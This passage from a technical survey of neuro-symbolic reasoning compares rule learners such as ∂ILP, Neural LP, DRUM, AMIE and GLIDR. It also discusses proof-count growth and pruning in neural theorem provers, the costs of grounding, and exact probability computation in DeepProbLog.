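`twoBordersAway(X, W) :- neighborOf(X, Z), neighborOf(Z, W)`

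`locatedIn(X, Y) :- twoBordersAway(X, W), locatedIn(W, Y)`

∂ILP can learn a definition of twoBordersAway, but the user has to specify beforehand that there will be one invented predicate with two arguments. The user also sets the number of rounds. Even with a suitable template, success can depend on the random starting weights. Learning which numbers are divisible by three takes two invented predicates, and only 10% of starting weights led to a correct solution. Evans and Grefenstette don't see this as a serious problem, since one can run the system many times and keep the run that fits the training data best.

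Memory is a harder limit. ∂ILP stores a value for every fact that could be stated with the given predicates and constants, and it does so for every pair of rules. If *n* is the number of possible facts, *c* the number of constants, *t* the number of rounds and *p* the number of rule pairs, the two largest items need

2 · *n* · *t* · *p*  and  3 · *n* · *c* · *p*

numbers. For the family of four, *n* is 33 and the total is about 276,000. UMLS, with 135 constants and 49 predicates, has some 893,000 possible facts. Three rounds with the same 464 pairs would take about 170 billion numbers, and in reality 49 predicates would generate far more than 464 pairs. Evans and Grefenstette first tried a cheaper version with one weight per rule, which would need 66 weights in the family example, but it kept getting stuck on the harder tasks.

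They call the need for templates "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included". To avoid writing templates by hand, they had a program list every possible template, smallest first, and tried them in batches on a large cluster of machines. This worked, but they admit that it replaced human effort with a massive amount of computation. According to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021), a later system called dNL-ILP learns rules directly instead of searching through restrictive templates. *GLIDR* nevertheless groups dNL-ILP with ∂ILP as methods whose memory use limits them to small problems.

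### Neural LP

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) allows a much narrower range of rule shapes in order to scale better. Its system, Neural LP, learns only chains, in which each condition starts from the constant where the previous one ended. The grandfather rule, for example, is a chain from X through Z to Y.

Each predicate becomes a matrix, a grid of numbers with one row and one column per constant. An entry is 1 if the knowledge base has a fact with the row's constant first and the column's constant second, and 0 otherwise. With Abe, Homer and Bart, the matrices for fatherOf and parentOf and their product look like this:

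```
            fatherOf           parentOf           product
          Abe Hom Bart       Abe Hom Bart       Abe Hom Bart
Abe        0   1   0          0   0   0          0   0   1
Homer      0   0   0          0   0   1          0   0   0
Bart       0   0   0          0   0   0          0   0   0
```

To answer `grandfatherOf(Q, Bart)`, Neural LP starts with a vector that has a 1 for Bart and a 0 for everyone else. Multiplying the parentOf matrix by this vector picks out Bart's column, which has a 1 for Homer. Multiplying the fatherOf matrix by the result picks out Homer's column, which has a 1 for Abe. The product of the two matrices does both steps at once, and its only 1 is in Abe's row and Bart's column. In a larger family, each entry of the product would count the paths between two people.

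So far the rule has been given. Neural LP learns it by taking a weighted average of all the matrices at each step, with weights (called attention) that add up to 1. Suppose we start from Bart, and the first step's weights are 0.8 for parentOf and 0.2 for fatherOf. The fatherOf matrix has no entry for Bart's father, so Homer's score is 0.8. If the second step's weights are 0.9 for fatherOf and 0.1 for parentOf, Abe's score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training raises the correct answer's score, here by moving more weight to parentOf in the first step and to fatherOf in the second.

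Multiplying the weights of the relations in a chain gives the rule's confidence, which is 0.72 for fatherOf–parentOf, 0.18 for fatherOf–fatherOf, 0.08 for parentOf–parentOf and 0.02 for parentOf–fatherOf. An NTP's confidence, by contrast, is a similarity between vectors.

With 237 predicates and three steps, using one weight per predicate per step requires 711 weights for each predicate in the conclusion. A separate weight for every chain would require 13.3 million. A small recurrent network generates the 711 weights one step at a time from the predicate in the query, so what it learns from one query can be applied to others.

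Neural LP also learns how long a rule should be. It keeps the result of every step and uses a second set of attention weights to select which earlier results to build on and which to include in the final answer, so a rule with one condition can outweigh a rule with two. The user still sets the maximum length, which Yang and colleagues put at 2 for their WordNet and Freebase experiments. They also added a reversed copy of each predicate, which makes the sibling rule possible because a reversed parentOf leads from a child to its parent. To keep the search manageable on the version of Freebase with 1,345 predicates, they limited each query to the 128 predicates that shared the most constants with it.

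### What DRUM changed

The saving in weights has a price, because chains that share a predicate also share its weight. Take two correct rules about uncles:

`uncleOf(X, Y) :- brotherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)`

`uncleOf(X, Y) :- husbandOf(X, Z), auntOf(Z, Y)`

An uncle can be a parent's brother or an aunt's husband. To use both rules equally, the weights for the first condition must be half brotherOf and half husbandOf, and those for the second must be half parentOf and half auntOf. All four combinations then get a confidence of 0.25, including the rule that a parent's husband, who is usually the father, is an uncle.

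Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved in *DRUM* that a single product of weighted averages cannot avoid this. If two rules of the maximum length differ in several conditions, some rules that mix their conditions must have at least as much confidence as the weaker of the two. The DRUM system adds up several such products, each with its own weights. With two products, one can hold the rule about a parent's brother and the other the rule about an aunt's husband, which removes the false combinations. The paper also proved that DRUM can represent any set of chain rules exactly if it has as many products as there are rules. To represent shorter rules, DRUM has an extra predicate that links every constant to itself, so a step that uses it changes nothing.

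Neural LP makes the predicted kind of mistake. On a dataset of family relations, two of its three most confident rules for "son" were wrong, including one stating that a brother is a son. Sadeghian and colleagues also asked two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced which rules, to read down each ranked list until they found an error. For "sister", DRUM's list had ten correct rules before the first error and Neural LP's had three. For "father", DRUM had five and Neural LP had two, and for "uncle" both had six. Three relations and two students are not much evidence, but the result agrees with the theorem. However, the proof guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The user also now has to choose the number of products as well as the maximum length.

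### Rules that are not chains

*Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey, criticises Neural LP for missing tree-like rules and other combinations of conditions. Full siblings are a simple example, because they share both a mother and a father:

`fullSiblingOf(X, Y) :- motherOf(Z, X), motherOf(Z, Y), fatherOf(W, X), fatherOf(W, Y)`

Here two paths must connect X to Y, one through the mother and one through the father. A chain can follow either path but can't require both. Neural LP could learn one rule about mothers and another about fathers and add their scores, which would rank full siblings above half-siblings. But neither rule would define a full sibling, and each would wrongly include some half-siblings.

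*Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to real data. The chain "X was born in Z if X works at Y and Y is located in Z" is correct for Alan Turing, who worked at Cambridge, but gives several answers for Geoffrey Hinton, who has had several workplaces. Requiring that X also graduated from Y narrows the candidates, but this puts two conditions on the same pair of variables, and a chain allows only one.

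### Taking the shape from the data

Symbolic rule miners avoid templates by drawing rules from facts already in the knowledge base. AnyBURL ("anytime bottom-up rule learning") does this by sampling paths. Suppose the knowledge base contains `grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart)`, and AnyBURL finds that Abe is Homer's father and Homer is Bart's parent. It replaces the three names with variables, which gives the grandfather rule, and then checks how often the rule is right elsewhere. The rule has two hops because the path does, so no one has to guess beforehand that two hops will be useful. "Anytime" means that the user can stop the search at any point and keep the rules found so far.

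AnyBURL can also produce rules that name specific entities, such as `speaks(X, English) :- livesIn(X, London)`, which Neural LP and DRUM cannot produce. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) describes a version that adds Object Identity, which requires different variables to stand for different things. Without it, the sibling rule makes Bart his own sibling, because Homer is Bart's parent and the variables for the two siblings can both stand for Bart. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026) compares two ways of limiting what AnyBURL learns.

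In *AMIE*, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues introduced a rule learner for knowledge bases that were too large for older ones. AMIE builds rules one condition at a time and counts the pairs of constants for which both a rule's body and its conclusion hold, a number called support. Adding a condition cannot raise support, so once a rule falls below a chosen minimum, AMIE can discard it and every rule that would extend it.

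AMIE also needs a way to judge rules without a list of false facts. Suppose a rule predicts birthplaces for ten people. The knowledge base lists the predicted birthplace for six of them, a different birthplace for one and no birthplace for the other three. Ordinary confidence counts the three unknown cases as errors and comes to 6/10. AMIE's measure ignores people with no recorded birthplace and assumes that the records are complete for everyone else, which gives 6/7, or about 0.86. The assumption suits birthplaces, because a person has only one, better than languages spoken, where one recorded language doesn't mean that the list is complete.

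AMIE+, released in 2015, is a faster version of AMIE. Users still choose the minimum support, and Zeman, Kliegr and Svátek report in *RDFRules* that a threshold set by hand often leads to a combinatorial explosion. Their extension lets users ask for the best *k* rules instead. Users of these miners choose thresholds and time limits but do not write the rules, so the miners do not fit Niu and colleagues' description of rule-based methods as relying on experts to construct the rules.

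### Learning the shape itself

Recent neural systems try to learn branches and cycles too, which makes the search much larger. For rule bodies with *L* conditions drawn from |*R*| predicates, Cheng and colleagues estimate that there are |*R*|^*L* possible chains and (*L*|*R*|)^*L* more general bodies. With three conditions and 237 predicates, the number rises from 13.3 million to about 359 million for each conclusion.

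In *GLIDR*, the user sets only the maximum number of variables. The system creates one slot for every pair of variables, so four variables give six slots. A slot can be filled with a predicate that is always true, which amounts to deleting the condition. In a rule for full siblings, four slots would hold motherOf and fatherOf, some of them reversed, and the slots for the pairs X–Y and Z–W would hold the always-true predicate. Training determines what fills each slot, and therefore the rule's shape. Cheng and colleagues' birthplace rule still doesn't obviously fit this scheme, because it needs two conditions on one pair.

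During inference, GLIDR keeps a weighted list of candidates for each variable and repeatedly narrows the lists until they agree. This is slower than multiplying matrices along a chain. GLIDR has to test each candidate answer separately, whereas Neural LP scores them all in one pass. Predicting the second constant of each FB15k-237 test fact took about 40 hours on four A100 GPUs. GLIDR must also be trained separately for each predicate that its rules conclude. A rule's body can include the predicate it concludes, but GLIDR checks that predicate only against stored facts. A learned rule for ancestorOf therefore would not use its own conclusions to reach further generations, as ∂ILP's does.

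Cheng and colleagues generate rules instead of searching for them. Their system, GRiD, represents a rule body as a grid that records which predicate links each variable to each other variable. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, produces the grid by starting from a random one and removing the noise in steps. GRiD first trains on small patterns of connected predicates taken from the knowledge graph. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for rules that score well on measures such as support and confidence, which gradient descent can't improve directly because they come from counting. In their experiments, the branching and cyclic rules complemented chain rules. The user has to set the size of the grid, which limits how many variables a rule can have.

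The main choices left to people, leaving aside rules that language models write, are these:

| System | Shape | Length | Number of rules | Constants in learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | Template fixes every variable position | Set by template | Copies of each template | No |
| ∂ILP | Template fixes the number of extra variables | Always two conditions | Two per predicate; user sets number of invented predicates | No |
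| Neural LP | Chains only | User sets maximum | All chains up to the maximum get a weight | No |
| DRUM | Chains only | User sets maximum | As Neural LP; user sets number of products | No |
| AMIE+ | Comes from the search | User sets maximum | Minimum support and confidence | Optional |
| AnyBURL | Comes from sampled paths | Limited by path length | Time limit and minimum quality | Yes |
| GLIDR | Learned, with one condition per pair of variables | User sets maximum number of variables | Separate training for each conclusion | No |
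| GRiD | Learned | User sets maximum number of variables | User keeps the top-ranked rules | No |

None of the eight systems in the table learns rules containing "not". For example, a child's aunt's brother is the child's uncle unless he is the child's father, and these systems would have to leave out that exception.

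## Why does the number of possible proofs grow so fast, and how far does pruning help?

Even one rule can produce an enormous number of proofs in a neural theorem prover (NTP), so restricting the shape of the rules does not make it fast. The proofs multiply because soft unification almost never ends a branch. For the goal `fatherOf(Abe, Z)` and 1,000 facts, Prolog keeps only the facts that name Abe's children, while an NTP keeps all 1,000.

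Rocktäschel and Riedel work through how much computation a single learned rule, `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`, needs with those 1,000 facts. The query supplies X and Y but leaves Z open. The first condition matches every fact to some degree, which gives 1,000 values for Z. For each value, the prover compares the second condition with all 1,000 facts, producing 1,000,000 proof scores. Only the highest score counts, so only one of the million proofs receives a gradient. Computing that gradient also requires storing the intermediate results of the whole calculation, so the prover can run out of memory as well as time.

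### Facts, rules and depth

With *F* facts, a rule with two conditions has *F*² possible proofs of each query, and a rule with three has *F*³. For 1,000 facts, that is a million proofs with two conditions and a billion with three. The UMLS training set has about 5,200 facts, so each two-condition rule has about 27 million possible proofs per query, and the 20 copies of it that Rocktäschel and Riedel used have more than 500 million in total. YAGO3, a public knowledge base that Minervini and colleagues mention, has about 9 million facts, which would give each two-condition rule about 81 trillion possible proofs per query.

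Extra rules cost less, as long as no rule can call on another. Twice as many rules then produce twice as many proofs.

Depth is much worse. Suppose that a prover has *n* rules, each with two conditions, and that it can either match a goal with a fact or expand it with any of the rules. Let T(*d*) be the number of different proof shapes with at most *d* nested rules, counting a match with a fact as one shape whichever fact it is. Then

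T(*d*) = *n* · T(*d* − 1)² + 1,  with T(0) = 1

The term is squared because a rule has two conditions, and any proof of one can be paired with any proof of the other. The 1 represents the direct match with a fact.

| Nested rules | Shapes with 2 rules | Shapes with 5 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 19 | 181 |
| 3 | 723 | 163,806 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and don't account for the NTP's ban on using the same rule twice. Rocktäschel and Riedel count depth differently, so their setting of 2 corresponds to one nested rule here.

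Replacing both 1s in the formula with the number of facts gives the number of proofs instead of the number of shapes. The Simpson example had four facts and one rule, so the formula gives 1 · 4² + 4 = 20, which matches the number of proofs found there. With 1,000 facts and five rules, the count is about 5 million for one nested rule and about 125 trillion for two.

In their survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) warn that the many extra proofs can cause computational problems in larger programs.

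### Keeping only the best partial proofs

Rocktäschel and Riedel made two changes to speed up the NTP. They grouped rules of the same shape so that a graphics processor could compute many similarities at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of proofs. They also proposed a shortcut called K-max, in which the prover matches the first condition of a rule with every fact, then keeps only the *K* best matches before it turns to the second condition. If *K* is 10, the example needs 1,000 comparisons for the first condition and 10,000 for the second, instead of just over a million in total without the shortcut.

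With this pruning, the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be exact. Rocktäschel and Riedel assume that a match outside the top *K* is unlikely to end up in the best proof, and they expect a close approximation if *K* is large enough. But the assumption looks weak when many facts fit the first condition of a rule equally well. Suppose a rule says that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour. If a country has nine neighbours, nine facts match `neighborOf(X, Z)` perfectly, and a prover with *K* = 5 drops four of them. If the knowledge base records the region of only one neighbour, that neighbour could be among the four. The paper gives neither the value of *K* nor any timings, so the actual gain is unknown.

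K-max also leaves a lot of computation. For every rule, the prover still compares the first condition with every fact, and then the second condition with every fact *K* times.

### Greedy NTPs

Minervini and colleagues noticed that finding the best fact for a goal is a nearest-neighbour problem, because the most similar fact is the one whose vectors lie closest to the goal's. Search engines and recommendation systems solve the same problem, and fast software for it already existed.

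Their first version, from 2018, used an approximate search and kept just one fact per goal. This saved enough memory to train on 112,581 facts from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, although the team described the speed gains as less drastic. On UMLS, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.88 to 0.76. Minervini and colleagues suspected the approximate search sometimes missed the closest fact. Both figures predate the correction of the faulty evaluation, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

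The 2019 version, the greedy NTP, uses an exact search for facts. The search may still have to scan the whole knowledge base, but it runs outside the network, so gradient descent only has to store calculations for the facts the search returns. If the prover keeps five facts per goal, the million proofs in the example shrink to 25. The search relies on an index of all the vectors, which goes out of date as training changes them. Minervini and colleagues rebuild the index every 10 batches, assuming the vectors change too little in between to matter.

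The greedy NTP also prunes rules. Within each template, it expands only the few rules whose heads are closest to the goal, so for a goal about grandpas it expands rules about grandfathers but not rules about neighbours. This is a compromise between Prolog, which expands only rules that match exactly, and the original NTP, which expands every rule.

For a goal that a single fact can settle, keeping only the best fact loses nothing, because the NTP would have ignored the others anyway. This doesn't hold for the first condition of a longer rule, where the greedy NTP has the same problem with the nine neighbours as K-max. In its experiments, it kept at most five facts per goal. Choosing rules by how closely their heads match the goal is also unreliable, because a rule with a close head may have conditions that nothing in the knowledge base satisfies.

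A smaller problem arises if the index joins a fact's three vectors into one long vector. Distance then adds up the mismatches in all three positions, whereas the NTP scores a fact only by its worst mismatch. Suppose one fact is at distance 0.5 from the goal in every position, and another is identical to the goal except for one constant at distance 0.7. The first fact gets the higher NTP score, 0.61 compared with 0.50, but the second is closer in the index, at 0.7 compared with 0.87. Keeping several facts makes the search less likely to miss the best one.

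Minervini and colleagues measured run times on WN18, an extract from WordNet with 151,442 facts, 40,943 constants and 18 predicates. They varied how many facts and rules the prover kept for each goal and timed one pass through the training data on a graphics processor. Training soon became infeasible as these numbers rose, and the prover ran out of memory at the largest settings. An NTP without pruning, which keeps every fact and rule, ran out of memory even on knowledge bases a fraction of the size of WordNet.

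Both provers fit in memory on the small benchmarks. There, the greedy NTP processed roughly ten times as many examples per second on Countries S1 and S2, and more than a hundred times as many on Kinship and Nations. Kinship and Nations have more facts than Countries and five to ten times as many rules, so there is more to prune. The greedy NTP also used less than a tenth of the memory.

Pruning did not lower accuracy on these benchmarks. The greedy NTP reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.72 on Kinship, 0.66 on Nations and 0.84 on UMLS, compared with corrected figures of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.80 for the original. On Countries S3 it scored 87.7, up from 56.7. These gains may not come from the pruning itself, because Minervini and colleagues also tuned the greedy NTP's learning rate and other settings separately for each experiment, while Rocktäschel and Riedel's original experiments used one learning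 rate throughout.

### Generating a few rules for each goal

The conditional theorem provers of Minervini and colleagues use a module called select to generate rules for each goal, rather than searching a fixed list. In its simplest form, select computes three vectors from the embedding of the goal's predicate, one for the head of a rule and one for each of two conditions. Given grandpaOf, a well-trained module would produce vectors close to those of grandfatherOf, fatherOf and parentOf, while auntOf would lead it to produce a different rule.

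On Nations, the conditional prover generated two rules for each goal, while the original NTP had to try sixty. The conditional prover's mean reciprocal rank was 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the greedy NTP. On Kinship and UMLS, its score was within 0.01 of the best greedy version's, so it apparently lost little by considering so few rules.

This design loses some transparency because the rules are hidden in the weights of a small network. Minervini and colleagues therefore built two other forms of the module. One makes each vector a weighted average of the known predicates. The other stores a list of rules that a person can read, and uses the goal to weight each one.

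The team also compared how well greedy and conditional provers train, using CLUTRR, a collection of artificial puzzles in which a program gets a set of family relations and must work out how two of the people are related. The training puzzles needed two to four steps. Conditional provers with five select modules reached almost perfect accuracy on these in fewer than 300 iterations, and later did well on longer puzzles too. Greedy NTPs had 32 rules, and the team tried keeping the best 5, 7, 9 or 11. None of these settings matched that accuracy on the training puzzles, even after careful tuning.

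Minervini and colleagues suggest that the cut-off causes the failure. A rule just outside the top five has no effect on the score, so gradient descent doesn't change it, even if a small change would make it the best rule available. A select module has no such cut-off, since its rules change smoothly with its weights. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it directly, for example by running the greedy NTP with all 32 rules to remove the cut-off. The prover might still have failed to learn, because *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) found that a rule that starts with a low score can go without updates even when the prover considers every rule.

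### Choosing among the generated rules

Morris, Minervini and Blunsom (2022), in *Learning Proof Path Selection Policies in Neural Theorem Proving*, showed that conditional provers can also become slow. Each select module produces only one rule for a given predicate. A sister can be a father's daughter or a sister's sister, so learning both rules takes two modules. In CLUTRR, up to five rules share the same conclusion. A conditional prover solved 36% of the four-step puzzles on average with one module and 80% with eight. Depth mattered even more. On ten-step puzzles, accuracy rose from 16% with one level of rules to 76% with five.

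With *n* modules, *m* conditions per rule and a depth of *d*, the amount of computation grows in proportion to (*nm*)^*d*. Each goal leads to *n* rules with *m* conditions each, so each level has *nm* times as many subgoals as the one above it. With five modules, two conditions per rule and a depth of five, the prover has to compare 100,000 subgoals with the known facts. T(*d*) is larger than this count at greater depths because it includes every combination of ways to prove the subgoals, rather than each subgoal once.

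The slowest run took 16.7 hours to evaluate the ten-step puzzles. Judging by the percentages that Morris and colleagues report, there were 122 of these puzzles, so each took about eight minutes on average.

Their solution, the adaptive conditional prover, trains all *n* modules but uses only *k* of them on any one goal. A small network with 30 hidden units selects the modules based on the goal. Morris and colleagues train this network by reinforcement learning, and the reward for choosing a module is the score of the best proof that results. This reduces the number of subgoals to (*km*)^*d*, where *m* is the number of conditions and *d* is the number of levels. With two conditions and four levels, using three modules out of eight cuts the number of subgoals from 65,536 to 1,296, about a fiftieth as many.

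The measured gains were more modest. On every test set, an adaptive prover that chose three of eight modules was faster than a prover that used all eight. But it was considerably slower than a conditional prover that had only three modules, because choosing takes time.

Three fixed modules are also the right comparison for accuracy, since an adaptive prover is only worth having if the three modules it chooses do better. Morris and colleagues tried choosing two or three modules out of five or eight, and only choosing three out of five improved accuracy. It scored higher than three fixed modules on eight of nine test sets, and the difference was statistically significant on three of them. On the seven-step puzzles, for example, accuracy rose from 79% to 86%.

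The published speed-up and accuracy gain therefore come from different provers. The prover that chose three of its eight modules was faster than one using all eight, but a prover trained with only three modules could have matched its accuracy in less time. Morris and colleagues expect the time spent choosing modules to matter less on larger problems, which follows from the formula but has not yet been shown.

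They also explain why a larger pool didn't help. When more modules train together, each one learns less on its own. A larger pool also makes it harder to find three modules that cover the necessary rules. Random sets of three solved 34% of the four-step puzzles when drawn from a pool of five, but only 20% when drawn from a pool of eight.

### Letting weak branches fail again

Wu and Li (2022), in *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN*, make some proof branches fail early, as they do in Prolog. Their prover ends a branch when the similarity of a match is below a fixed threshold. It also uses a recurrent network, a type of network that produces sequences, to predict which predicates a proof is likely to need. For a goal about a grandfather, the network might list fatherOf and parentOf, and the prover then searches only the facts and rules that involve these predicates. Training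 alternates between the two parts. The prover learns from the selected facts and rules and records which ones produced good matches, and the recurrent network then learns to predict those.

A threshold could discard useful proofs early in training, when the embeddings are still random and even "grandpa" and "grandfather" may look unrelated. Wu and Li reduce this risk by pretraining the embeddings with ComplEx.

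They report a speed-up of more than ten times over older methods, with some loss of accuracy, and a small improvement over the conditional prover. The speed comparison uses the average time per training iteration, so it does not show how long training takes in total.

The loss of accuracy is hard to judge because Wu and Li trained on 30% of the facts in Kinship, Nations and UMLS, but compared their results with published figures from the earlier experiments, which used 80%. On UMLS, the correct fact ranked first in 59% of their questions, compared with 75% for the conditional prover, but the smaller training set may account for much of that gap. The column they label "NTP" contains the uncorrected 2017 results of NTP-lambda.

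Researchers continue to look for faster proof search, for example in *DeepProofLog* (2025), which deals with logic programs that attach probabilities to proofs.

### The cost of grounding

Many neuro-symbolic systems don't use soft unification, but they face similar growth when they ground their rules, that is, replace the variables with constants. The grandfather rule has three variables. Kinship has 104 constants, so a rule of this shape has 104³, or about 1.1 million, ground versions. On WN18RR, a harder version of WN18 with the same 40,943 constants, it has about 69 trillion. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes theorem proving as the more efficient alternative, because it grounds only the statements relevant to a given query.

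In *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI*, Ontiveros, Giannini and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this grounding is necessary. In the systems they tested, ComplEx first scores each possible fact. A second network then adjusts the score of a conclusion using the conditions of every ground rule that leads to it, so this network has less to compute when there are fewer ground rules.

Two settings control the number of possible proofs. Width is the number of conditions in a ground rule that may be missing from the known facts, and depth is the number of levels on which the system may try to prove them. Suppose the query is `grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart)` and the knowledge base contains `fatherOf(Abe, Homer)` but not `parentOf(Homer, Bart)`. At width 0, the system discards this ground rule. At width 1 and depth 2, it keeps the rule and looks for another rule that proves Homer is Bart's parent.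 A variant accepts the missing fact without proof and relies on the score that ComplEx gave it.

In the worst case, the size of the calculation grows as *C*^(min(*w*, *v* − 2) · *d*), where *C* is the number of constants, *w* the width, *d* the depth and *v* the number of variables in the longest chain rule. The query fixes two variables, which leaves *v* − 2 open. For a rule with three variables, width 0 removes the dependence on *C*, while width 1 and depth 2 give *C*², or about 1.7 billion for WN18RR. Actual growth is much slower because a typical constant in WN18RR occurs in only a few facts.

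Ontiveros and colleagues compared the narrowest setting (width 0, depth 1) with a wider and deeper one (width 1, depth 2) in three systems. SBR applies the rules strictly, R2N learns how to combine their conditions, and DCR lies in between. The rules for both datasets came from AMIE.

| Dataset | System | MRR, narrow → wide | Training hours, narrow → wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | SBR | 0.869 → 0.877 | 2.5 → 12.0 |
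| Kinship | DCR | 0.901 → 0.901 | 4.6 → 4.5 |
| Kinship | R2N | 0.940 → 0.918 | 2.7 → 13.6 |
| Kinship | ComplEx alone | 0.859 | 0.2 |
| WN18RR | SBR | 0.440 → 0.447 | 6.1 → 18.8 |
| WN18RR | DCR | 0.442 → 0.456 | 7.3 → 20.7 |
| WN18RR | R2N | 0.442 → 0.441 | 5.7 → 20.1 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx alone | 0.427 | 0.3 |

On WN18RR, the wider setting roughly tripled the training time and raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.014 at most. R2N did slightly worse with the wider setting on both datasets. Even the narrow setting took 12 to 24 times as long to train as ComplEx alone. It clearly improved R2N's results on Kinship, but the gain on WN18RR was only about 0.015 for any system. Full grounding was not feasible on either dataset with the researchers' workstation, and they considered any depth above 2 very impractical for large knowledge graphs.

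Shallow grounding is not always enough. Ontiveros and colleagues also made three versions of Countries whose questions need one, two or three applications of the rule that location is transitive. Only a grounding depth of 3 let all the systems do well on the three-step questions. The narrow setting may have done well on Kinship and WN18RR just because few of their questions need a long chain.

Countries is small enough for full grounding, but the systems generally gained less over ComplEx with full grounding than with limited grounding. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant ground rules. They cite a theorem that, for this type of network, an upper limit on the error on new data rises with the size of the grounded network, though the actual error need not rise. The experiment still gives a reason to leave out ground rules even when there is enough memory for them.

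### What pruning leaves

The remedies deal with different sources of growth:

| Remedy | Facts | Rules | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-max | Fewer combinations, but still a comparison with every fact | No change | No change to the limit |
| Greedy NTP | A few nearest facts per goal | A few nearest rules per template | Slower growth, still exponential |
| Conditional prover | No change from the select module | A few generated rules per goal | Grows as (*nm*)^*d* |
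| Adaptive conditional prover | No change from the choice of modules | *k* of *n* modules per goal | Grows as (*km*)^*d* |
| Wu and Li's prover | Only facts with predicted predicates | Only rules with predicted predicates | Weak branches end early |
| Limited grounding | Width limits the missing facts | No change | User sets a low limit |

Growth with the number of facts is the easiest to control, because a nearest-neighbour search can pick out a handful of facts from a very large store. Growth with the number of rules is also manageable if a network can learn which rules suit a goal. Growth with proof depth is harder to control because choosing fewer rules only slows it. Even if a perfect selector chose exactly one two-condition rule for each goal, the number of proof shapes would still be T(*d*) = T(*d* − 1)² + 1, which is 26 with three nested rules, 677 with four and 458,330 with five.

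## What does it cost to compute the probability of an answer exactly?

After a prover finds the proofs of an answer, it must combine them into one number. An NTP takes the minimum within each proof and the maximum across proofs. This needs almost no extra computation, but the result is not a probability. If a proof needs two independent matches that each hold with probability 0.5, both hold with probability 0.25, but the NTP's score is 0.5. If an answer has two independent proofs that each hold with probability 0.5, at least one holds with probability 0.75, but the NTP's score is still 0.5.

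### Possible worlds

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, started from a language that already had well-defined probabilities and added neural networks to it. That language, ProbLog, is a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. Here is their burglar alarm example, slightly shortened and with different numbers:

```
0.5 :: burglary
0.5 :: earthquake
0.8 :: hearsAlarm(Mary)
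alarm :- burglary
alarm :- earthquake
calls(Mary) :- alarm, hearsAlarm(Mary)
```

Each of the three facts is true or false independently of the others, which gives eight combinations, called possible worlds. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of what is true and what is false in it. The probability of a query is the sum over all the worlds in which the query holds. Mary calls in three of the eight:

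| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears the alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 |

The probability that Mary calls is therefore 0.6. She has two proofs of calling, one through the burglary and one through the earthquake, each with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding them gives 0.8, which is too high because it counts the world with both a burglary and an earthquake twice. If burglary and earthquake had probability 0.9 each, the sum would be 1.44. Treating the proofs as independent gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, also too high because both proofs fail if Mary doesn't hear the alarm. The NTP's method gives 0.5.

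In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply the probabilities of facts. The standard test is to add handwritten digits. The network outputs ten probabilities for each image, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and a rule written by the user defines addition. The probability that two images add up to 8 is the total probability of the nine combinations from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. The training examples are labeled only with the sum, but gradient descent can still train the network by working back through the addition. Manhaeve and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained directly on the sums learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Their model could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, because it didn't have to learn the rule for addition.

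These probabilities are exact only in that the arithmetic is right. They will still be wrong if the facts are not independent or the network is overconfident.

### Why exact counting is hard

Listing the worlds works for three facts but not for many more, because *n* facts give 2ⁿ worlds, or about a billion for 30 facts. DeepProbLog avoids the list. It grounds the rules that the query depends on and turns them into a logical formula, here "Mary hears the alarm, and there is a burglary or an earthquake". It then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and evaluates the circuit:

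0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

The 0.5 × 0.5 is the probability of an earthquake without a burglary. Compilation has to rearrange the formula in this way so that the two sides of each plus sign can never be true together. Evaluating a finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, but compiling it can be very slow, and the circuit can be enormous.

The general problem is called weighted model counting. A model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to every fact that makes the formula true. Each assignment has a weight, which is the product of the weights of its individual values, and the weighted model count is

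WMC(formula) = sum of the weights of all its models

With probabilities as weights, this is the probability that the formula holds. Computing it is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). #P is a class of counting problems, such as how many solutions a puzzle has, in which checking one proposed solution is quick. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in #P. Here "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would also tell us whether a puzzle has any solution, which is itself a hard problem. Nobody has found a fast method for a #P-hard problem or proved that none exists. #P-hardness describes the worst case, and the probability is easy to compute for many formulas, including the one about Mary.

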